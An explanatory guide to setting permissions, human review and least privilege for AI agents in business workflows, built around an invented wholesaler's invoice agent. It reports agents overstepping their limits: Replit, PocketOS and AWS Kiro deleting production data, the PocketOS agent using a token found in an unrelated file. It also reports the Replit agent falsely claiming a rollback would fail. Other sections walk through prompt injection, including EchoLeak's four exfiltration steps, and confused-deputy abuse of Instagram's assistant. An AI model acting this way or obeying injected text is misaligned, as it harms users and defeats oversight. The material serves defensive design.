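# Permissions, human review and named accountability for AI systems connected to business workflows

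## What changes when an AI system is connected to business software?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read from or change another system, such as "look up order" or "create payment". A connector is the software link that gives the agent access to a business application. Companies now connect agents to their email, accounts, customer records and payment systems. Each connection comes with permissions, which are software-enforced rights to read certain data or perform certain actions. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work, whether or not it built the agent. It has to decide what the agent may read and do, and which actions a person must review before the agent proceeds.

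The agents that businesses are adopting generally run on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), "agent" has no agreed definition, but agents usually plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence.

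### From a drafted reply to a refund

When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, a chatbot with no connections can draft an apology and suggest what to do next, but an employee has to send the email, mark the order as damaged and issue the refund. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a system as its hands. It adds that the model cannot see the order record, so it fills the gaps by inference, which can lead to mistakes that waste hours. An agent with access to the mailbox, the order system and the payment tool can look up the order first and then do all three tasks itself.

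Connecting an AI agent to business software saves the company time but removes a check that nobody had to design. When an employee acted on the AI's draft, that person had the chance to catch a mistake before it had any effect. When the agent issues a refund itself, a wrong amount has already left the account. IMDA lists several ways tool use can fail: the agent may call a tool that does not exist, choose the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. One error can also cause another, as when an invented stock figure leads to an oversized reorder. How much these errors matter depends largely on whether someone can undo the action. The agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, for example, but cannot take back an email it sent to a customer.

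### The invoice agent

The worked examples use an invented wholesaler and illustrative figures. The wholesaler has 40 staff and receives 600 supplier invoices a month. Of these, 480 are below $400 and average $200, for a total of $96,000. The other 120 are above $400 and average $5,000, for a total of $600,000. Those below $400 therefore make up four fifths of the invoices but about 14 per cent of the $696,000 billed.

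The wholesaler's agent reads invoices from a shared mailbox, matches each one to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price) and prepares the payment. Preparing a payment and releasing it are separate permissions, so the company can let the agent prepare payments without letting it release them.

### Two official documents

Two official documents from 2026 advise organisations on agents, and neither has the force of law.

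IMDA wrote the first document, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched it in Davos on 22 January, according to her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends practices but attaches no penalties, and IMDA says it will need continuous updating. Many of its examples are companies' accounts of their own systems, including those of the bank OCBC, Tencent and PwC. These are useful descriptions of what the companies chose to do but weak evidence that it worked.

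The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the second document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The six agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Their disclaimer describes the material as general information that should not be treated as legal advice, and they accept no liability for losses.

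The agencies are stricter than IMDA. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. IMDA also wants narrow access, but it includes the case of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs the monthly payroll, including the bank transfer, within hardware-enforced limits. Under the agencies' standard, it is hard to defend an invoice agent that pays suppliers by itself and much easier to defend one that prepares payments for a person to release, although the second agent still handles bank details and prices.

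Neither text fits a 40-person company well. IMDA, for instance, divides responsibilities among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but at the wholesaler two or three people would hold all of those roles.

### The path of one request

Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeper asks the agent to prepare payment for a $200 invoice that arrived this morning. There are six steps between this request and the new record in the accounts, and the company can set a limit at each one.

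1. The agent's software joins the bookkeeper's instruction to a set of standing instructions, a list of available tools and, once the agent has opened it, the text of the invoice. All of this goes to the model. The company can restrict who may instruct the agent, and it can leave tools off the list.

2. The model produces either an answer in words or a request to use a tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a standard for connecting AI systems to other software, and its designers intend tools to be "model-controlled": the model can find and invoke them without a separate command from the user. The company can write a limit into the standing instructions at this point, such as "never prepare a payment without a purchase order". The model will usually produce output that complies, but nothing forces it to.

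3. A tool request is a short structured message that contains the tool's name and its inputs. An example in the Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) names a tool, "search", and gives it the query "otters". The invoice agent's message would name "create payment" and give a supplier number, an amount and a date. Because the message has a fixed form, ordinary software can check it, refuse an amount above a ceiling, or hold it until a person approves, edits or rejects it. A stop of that last kind is a review point, and the person who decides there is the reviewer.

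4. The connector carries the request to the accounting application. A connector can offer fewer functions than the application has, for instance reading purchase orders without changing them. IMDA also suggests using this layer to log every exchange and to filter out sensitive data.

5. An access token travels with the request. This is a digital credential that lets its holder use an application within stated limits, usually for a limited time. In the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), one server issues the token, after dealing with the user where necessary; the agent's software presents it on the user's behalf; and the server that guards the application accepts it. A token can cover draft payments and exclude their release.

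6. The accounting application applies its own rules and writes the record. Here the company can cap payments or lock suppliers' bank details. The result then goes back to the model, which may call another tool. As the technology company TinyFish points out, an MCP result describes what happened and carries nothing about whether the action had authority to happen. That information has to come from an audit log: a record, which the agent cannot alter, of each action, the permission behind it and the person who approved it.

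The limit in step 2 is an instruction that the model may not follow, whereas those in steps 3 to 6 hold whatever the model produces, if they are configured correctly. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that prevent an agent from calling a tool over instructions not to use it, and advises extra monitoring or human review where a company has to rely on instructions.

A connector does not automatically include the review point in step 3. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but does not require it. Model Context Protocol (2024) contains the same sentence. The protocol also prescribes no particular way for users and agents to interact, so whether the bookkeeper sees a confirmation prompt depends on the product the wholesaler bought and its settings.

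### What the agent can do, and how far it decides

When an organisation connects an AI agent to business software, it sets what IMDA calls the agent's action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and the permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards its goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved.

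An agent's action-space and its autonomy can vary independently. The wholesaler could give its agent a small action-space and a lot of autonomy by letting it read every invoice, order and delivery note and choose how to investigate why 30 of them don't match, without the power to change anything. Or it could give the agent a large action-space and very little autonomy by providing tools to create payments and edit supplier records, but requiring it to follow a fixed procedure with a person's approval at every step. Some products widen the action-space without anyone fully intending it. For example, an agent that operates a computer through screen, mouse and keyboard can do nearly anything that a person at that computer could do.

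IMDA treats the scope of an agent's actions as a factor in how severe a failure is, and the agent's autonomy as a factor in how likely one is. A detailed procedure might make wrong payments rarer, but only a limit on the payment tool caps how much each one can cost.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. The right-hand column below applies them to the wholesaler, assuming that its agent is also allowed to release payments and that the company sets its threshold at $400.

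| Level | When a person approves | At the wholesaler each month (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | All 600 matches and all 600 payments |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps, such as a payment or a change to a database; the person can also pause the agent or take over | All 600 payments |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | 120 payments, worth $600,000 |
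| Agent operates, human observes | Never beforehand; someone may audit the actions later | None |

The name of the third level can be misleading, because the person approves only the exceptions. At the wholesaler, $96,000 a month would leave the account without anyone approving it first. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the other limits would catch. The first level is not necessarily the safest, because people who confirm hundreds of routine items tend to stop looking at them (automation bias).

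A company can also set different levels for different actions by the same agent. Tencent's coding assistant, one of IMDA's cases, reads files without approval but by default needs approval to edit them. The invoice agent could likewise read purchase orders without approval but need it for every payment.

### Least privilege, agent identity, prompt injection and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The invoice agent, for example, can read the invoice mailbox and the purchase orders but cannot open the payroll. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that organisations often grant too much access at the design stage. Their example is a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

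An agent identity is an account or credential that belongs to one agent, so that its actions can be limited and told apart from those of people. If the wholesaler's invoice agent borrows the bookkeeper's login instead, the accounts show the bookkeeper's name on payments the agent prepared. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent that is accountable for it. Standards for agent identity are still being developed. In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to ask industry how organisations might identify agents in their systems.

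Prompt injection is text in an email, document or web page that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a sentence telling any AI that reads it to change the supplier's bank details, and the system might do so. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how a model handles text. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command. Developers can stop that attack because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It receives a bookkeeper's request and the supplier's invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Filters and training lower the odds of a successful attack, but David C thinks it quite possible that no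 one will ever rule it out.

A program with high permissions becomes a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks those permissions gets the program to use them on their behalf. For example, a warehouse temp who isn't allowed to see salaries could find out what a colleague earns by asking a personnel agent that has access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a costlier scenario, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who has taken over a minor tool in the workflow then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every recorded action.

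David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Read literally, the rule would stop the agent that opens the wholesaler's invoices from preparing payments, because anyone can email the shared mailbox and no stranger should be able to create a payment. The company would have to split the job. One agent could read the invoices and pass on only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, and ordinary software could then check these against the purchase order before anything reaches the payment tool.

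## What has gone wrong when AI systems had too much access?

The harm in the incidents that companies and researchers documented in 2025 and 2026 had three causes. Sometimes an AI system made a mistake with permissions it already had. Sometimes it carried out an unauthorized request from an outsider. And sometimes thieves stole an AI product's access tokens and used them directly, without any error by the AI. The cause matters because a control that prevents mistakes may not stop someone from using a stolen token.

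### Mistakes with permissions the agent already had

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit. Replit's AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, and that it deleted his database anyway.

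The agent was working in a development environment, where programmers try out changes, but it could also write to the production database, which holds the live data. The only review step was Lemkin's own instruction, which no software enforced. The agent had told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that already described a rollback covering database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

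Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility. According to NDTV, he called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production databases, which narrows the agent's permissions, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

A similar mistake did more damage at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for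 an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete production data, which the agent did in nine seconds.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and confirms the main facts. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, the interface that other software uses, took effect immediately and required no confirmation. It also removed the volume's backups from view. Nobody had given the agent this token for its task, so the case is only loosely a mistake within granted rights. But nothing prevented the agent from reading the file, and Railway's system treated the request as valid.

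Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. That Saturday morning, his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and he spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He says Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that each one was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Tom's Hardware reads his post as accepting some of the blame. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Crane says less about PocketOS's own part. The company had left a powerful token in a readable file and had no usable backup from the previous three months.

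The parties disagree more sharply about a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Unnamed employees told the newspaper that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on and that the service was down for 13 hours, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change. This time it had its operator's permissions, which an error had made broader than anyone expected.

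Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It adds that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times had claimed at least two AWS outages; Amazon says the second never happened. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets production access. Its statement does not describe what Kiro did, so the claim about the deletion relies on unnamed sources. Both versions include a role with too much access, which the company would have to correct whichever is right.

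### Requests from people who had no right to make them

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant to take over routine account recovery from human staff. The assistant could reset passwords, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. It therefore posed a different kind of risk from Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a wrong answer about a refund that led to a legal ruling but could not act on anyone's account.

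Attackers asked the Instagram assistant to add their own email address to someone else's account. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for doing this spread on Telegram at the end of May. The system then sent password reset links to the new addresses, as The Decoder explains, without checking that they belonged to the accounts' owners. Whoever opened a link could take over the account.

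Meta's filing with the Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 people as affected. SecurityWeek notes that the true number may be lower, because Meta counted some resets that the rightful owners may have made. According to the filing, the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, more than six weeks later. Intruders posted images from the dormant Obama White House account, and other victims' contact details and messages were at risk. Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the links and forced password resets. It told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that it had secured all the accounts.

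A Meta lawyer quoted in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) said the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributed the breach to a bug. If so, the fault was in ordinary software, and a better model would not have fixed it. The assistant was still a confused deputy, because it could change the login details of accounts whose owners were not in the conversation.

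The attackers in the Instagram case typed their request openly. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how an outsider could hide one. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files that each employee can open. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack, which researchers at the security company Aim Security developed in January 2025:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request so that Microsoft's filter does not catch it.
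2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and puts confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and this sends the data to the attacker. A Microsoft Teams service that the software trusts passes the request along.

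The employee did not have to click on anything. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so an administrator might well have seen it as a read-only tool. There was also no obvious place to require a review, because the employee had only asked a question.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in May 2025, before its public disclosure in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that arose when a user connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. Data would have leaked from the provider's servers, so the user's company might have seen no trace of the leak on its own computers. ShadowLeak has no publicly known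 victims either.

### Stolen access tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses connected it to their customer records in Salesforce, and in August 2025 attackers stole the access tokens that Drift held for those connections. In Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the attackers exported large volumes of data between 8 August and at least 18 August. The attackers then searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

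The attackers could use the tokens to query Salesforce directly, so they did not need to deceive the chat agent, and a confirmation prompt inside Drift would not have appeared. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, which ended the access but could not bring back the copied data. Google's investigators said the problem was not caused by a weakness in Salesforce's platform and referred questions about the breach to Salesloft.

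The Google report shows how limiting access can contain an attack. The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift, and no others at the same companies.

In April 2026 the web hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began with broad permissions granted to an AI office assistant. Context.ai, which makes the assistant, says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker then used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer, so the assistant's access came through an employee's sign-up.

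From there the attacker reached internal systems and customers' environment variables, settings that programs read when they run. According to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*, Vercel says only variables it had classed as non-sensitive were exposed and it has no evidence of access to sensitive ones. Someone also offered the stolen data for $2 million, but Trend Micro marks the sale as unverified. Vercel's chief executive publicly named Context.ai as the origin of the breach, while Context.ai pointed to the employee's choice and Vercel's own settings.

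### What would have stopped each one?

The table compares three controls. Nobody can rerun these incidents, so the entries are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Incident | Narrower permission | Approval by a person | Backup out of the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Yes, if software enforced it | Limits the loss |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes, if Railway's API required it | Limits the loss |
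| AWS Cost Explorer | Yes | Probably | Might shorten the outage |
| Instagram | Yes | Only if the reviewer checked who owned the address | No |
| EchoLeak | Partly: less data to leak | No | No |
| Salesloft Drift | Partly: less data to steal | No | No |
| Vercel | Probably | Only when the employee connected the product | No |

Narrower permissions help in every row of the table, though they do not always prevent the harm. Copilot has to read some confidential files to be useful, and Drift needed some customer records, so in those cases narrower permissions only reduce how much an attacker can take.

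Approval works best against mistakes, where a person can see an odd request before it takes effect. *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, from the Russian news outlet RIAMO, reports that the data-security company Cyera reviewed 344 incidents at companies and estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of them. Cyera sells AI security products, and its estimate depends on reviewers noticing the problem, which they may not do. Amazon says that one outage on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so the error got through even with a person between the AI's suggestion and the action.

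Backups cannot undo a disclosure, but they can restore deleted files if they are kept where the agent cannot reach them. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that he recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not alter.

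Suppose the invoice agent at the invented wholesaler can prepare payments but cannot release them or edit suppliers' bank details. If it matches a $5,000 invoice to the wrong order, the person who releases payments has a chance to notice. If an invoice contains hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details, the agent has no tool for doing so. A thief with the agent's token could fill the system with false draft payments and copy the purchase prices, but could not move money with that token alone. A backup would restore the accounting records but would not bring back a payment or keep a competitor from using the copied prices.

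### What case reports cannot show

The incidents show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The cases were drawn from 7,246 public reports covering September 2023 to May 2026, and RIAMO puts the number with actual damage at 137, including 65 deletions. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many agents were running and how many actions they took. The wholesaler's agent handles 7,200 invoices a year. One wrong payment might lead to a case report, while the other 7,199 invoices would leave no public trace.

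Amazon argues that a person working manually with the same misconfigured role could also have caused an outage. Case reports cannot show whether agents make such mistakes more often than employees do, because nobody collects employees' mistakes in the same way.

Dramatic cases also get more attention. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same API function and asked for help on the company's forum. A Railway employee replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the deletion was immediate and permanent. It is unclear whether an AI agent was involved. Few people heard about that loss, but Crane's post spread widely, and Railway changed its API within days.

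Early versions of a story can outlast later corrections. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's public incident monitor, reports "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. Other stories are hard to check. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that deleted about 48,000 files, but the account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Cross later listed the file deletion alongside Baude's incident.

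An agent's explanation of its own mistake is also weak evidence. Crane published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. Such a text can be plausible without accurately explaining why the agent acted, and the Replit agent's false statement about the rollback is a reason for caution. An audit log would be better evidence of what happened, though it would not explain the model's choice either.

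None of the incidents above involved an agent that pays suppliers or handles personnel records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe two hypothetical attacks, one on procurement and one on billing and refunds. The wholesaler therefore has to draw its lessons mostly from coding tools, a chatbot and a sales assistant, which may fail differently from an invoice agent.

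## How do you decide what data and actions the system may reach?

Narrower permissions would have reduced the harm in every incident from Replit to Vercel. A company first has to decide whether a task needs an agent at all. If it does, the company has to know which data and actions the task requires before it can narrow the agent's permissions.

### Whether to connect an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, largely because nobody can yet check an agent reliably. Agents inherit the language model's vulnerability to prompt injection, and each tool or data source gives attackers another way in. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation, and existing tests capture only part of real working conditions, so a good test result offers limited assurance. Until testing improves, the agencies want organisations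 to assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The agencies' other recommendations are less strict. The agencies tell operators to require human approval for high-impact actions and to issue temporary credentials for privileged ones, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. They also suggest starting with low-risk tasks and widening access in phases, so their stricter advice is probably best read as a rule about where to begin.

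IMDA asks companies to assess each use separately by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Harm depends on how much error the business can tolerate, how sensitive the data is and whether someone can reverse the action. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside content. After applying its limits, the company judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable. IMDA takes this approach because agents can be valuable and people cannot continuously watch large numbers of them.

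The weakness of this approach is that companies score themselves. Dayos, which sells agent software, told IMDA that it scored its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest tier, 60 per cent of requests, without an engineer. That tier includes password resets, which Dayos considers fully reversible. At Instagram, attackers used password resets to take over accounts, and Meta could not take back anything they had read. Dayos's agent serves only its own staff, which lowers the risk, but its three criteria don't cover who can make a request.

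The private-banking subsidiary of OCBC, a Singapore bank, has to document where clients' wealth comes from. By OCBC's own account, its agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo for staff to check. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they cannot decide on credit or accept a client. The agencies' rule would exclude this use because the documents are highly sensitive, even though the agents only read and draft.

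The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, says it sorts agents into five levels by factors such as the actions they can take, the data they see and the human oversight they have. Agents at the lower levels need a light review, those in the middle an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels a review of how they fit into the company's systems. MSD says it will not enable the higher levels until it has software that enforces its policies while agents run. Neither company's account includes error rates. A 40-person company could not run three review routes, but it can spend more time reviewing the agents that can do more.

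IMDA's factors conflict for the wholesaler's invoice agent. The procedure is simple and most of the amounts are small, but payments are hard to reverse and anyone can email the invoice mailbox. Together, these factors support a tightly limited agent.

### When fixed rules are enough

IMDA notes that deterministic workflows, in which software follows the same rules every time, suit some tasks better than agents do. The agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

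OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would handle the same invoice job. All three can process an approved invoice, but they respond differently when a document-signing subscription the job depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks someone. The conventional software stops because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewal would help it finish the job and try to pay. The vendor and amount might be within its limits, but nobody authorised a new contract. OpenAI sells agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

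Fixed rules can't handle unfamiliar cases. If the wholesaler's suppliers all send invoices in one electronic format, ordinary software can compare the supplier number, order number and amount, pay the matches and leave the rest to the bookkeeper. Hidden instructions in an invoice would have no effect, because no language model reads it. If the invoices arrive as scans in dozens of layouts, a model is useful for reading them.

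The wholesaler can also combine the two by using a model to read the invoices and fixed rules to decide whether to pay them. IMDA says most business deployments mix rules with some autonomy.

### From a task to a list of permissions

If the wholesaler goes ahead, it can work out the agent's permissions in seven steps before it connects anything.

1. Write down the task, including where it ends. "Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and pay the ones that match" clearly excludes renewing a subscription. "Handle our invoices" does not.

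2. List the tools the task needs and remove the others. The company should not rely on the agent to pick the least powerful tool. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases. The company should also check the list after software updates, because a connector that can only read today may gain a function that writes.

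3. Separate reading from writing. An agent that can only read purchase orders cannot corrupt them, though it could still leak them. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store code. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs two read-only tools. With one common type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project its user can open.

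4. Restrict the records and fields. The invoice agent needs one mailbox folder, not the whole mailbox, and open purchase orders rather than ten years of old ones. Within an order, it needs the supplier, items, quantities and prices but not the buyer's notes from the negotiation.

5. Restrict amounts and recipients. A limit on each payment is not enough by itself, because an agent that made one $400 payment a minute would send out $24,000 in an hour. The company also needs a daily total and a list of suppliers the agent may pay.

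6. Set an expiry date. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the company checked the agent's permissions only when it first deployed it, and other agents later came to depend on it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, add that a token can remain valid after the task is finished. If the wholesaler gives its agent extra access to clear a backlog, that access should end with the backlog, even if the token has weeks left. Very frequent renewals can backfire, however, because people get tired of them and grant blanket approval.

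7. Decide what the agent may pass to another agent. IMDA recommends that permissions generally be non-transferable. Surapani and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the job was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The invoice agent should pass on only the few fields that the next step needs, and never its access token.

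### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get authority to act. They argue that a company has to apply least privilege at five levels:

- Tool inventory: which tools the agent can see. The invoice agent has no tool for editing supplier records.
- Invocation: whether the current step needs a particular tool. The invoice agent needs the payment tool eventually, but not while it is still reading an email.
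- Argument: which inputs the agent may give the tool. For "create payment", these include the supplier and the amount.
- Data: how much of a tool's answer reaches the model. If the accounting application returns a full supplier record, other software can remove the bank details first.
- Delegation: what a second agent receives. An agent that only summarises invoices should not inherit the right to pay them.

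A company that reviews only which tools the system has may remove "delete supplier" but leave "create payment" open to any amount and recipient. Permissions for individual tool calls are also easy to miss, because a permission list normally covers the whole job. For example, the wholesaler could make the payment tool available only after ordinary software has confirmed a match.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether such a scheme works. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. Otherwise, an invoice agent could score well even if its limits blocked half the genuine invoices.

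### The rights of the person behind the agent

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. Otherwise, they can use the agent to get around the company's restrictions. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a software-update agent broad write access. An insider without IT privileges asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, which may erase the record of who attacked or entered the network.

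The maximum set by the rule is often too high. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8 per cent of which had more access than they needed. These figures come from technical systems and may not describe a wholesaler's accounting software. But excess permissions could survive there for the same reason, which is that the people who hold them rarely use them. An agent might use them by mistake or because of an instruction in an email. Kiro had such excess permissions in the AWS outage.

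The wholesaler's bookkeeper has an account that can pay out $100,000 a day. An agent limited only by the bookkeeper's permissions could pay out the same amount. The company should therefore give the agent only those of the bookkeeper's permissions that the task needs.

If the warehouse manager can also instruct the agent, the company has to apply those tests to each person separately. IMDA notes that current identity systems, which usually assume a single individual, have trouble when one agent acts for several people with different permissions. A company of 40 people may find it simpler to let only the bookkeeper instruct the invoice agent.

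### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

Even a short list of permissions can contain a dangerous combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The EchoLeak attack exploited all three in Microsoft 365 Copilot, using the web address of an image to communicate externally.

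Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar warning into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or another reliable check has to validate them.

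Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward its user's inbox to an attacker. The company running the assistant can block the attack by removing any one of the three properties. It can let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or require a person to check each draft before it goes to an untrusted recipient.

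In *New prompt injection papers*, a post of 2 November 2025, Willison welcomed adding the ability to change things to the list, because an attacker can do damage without stealing data. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads suppliers' emails and manages the warehouse's delivery calendar might see nothing confidential, yet a false email could lead it to cancel all of Monday's deliveries. Meta replied that an agent with this combination might, for example, work in a tight sandbox, an environment cut off from live systems. According to Willison, Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

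Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, so it would not have protected PocketOS, where no outsider was involved.

Another difficulty arises when an agent loses a permission partway through a session. Meta thinks an agent can safely browse the web and then open internal systems if its ability to communicate is switched off first. Parkinson and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would forbid this sequence. Each property the agent has had would count until the session ends and the system discards everything the agent has read, because hostile text from a web page stays in the agent's context after its web access ends. They have not tested the proposal, and it would stop some useful work.

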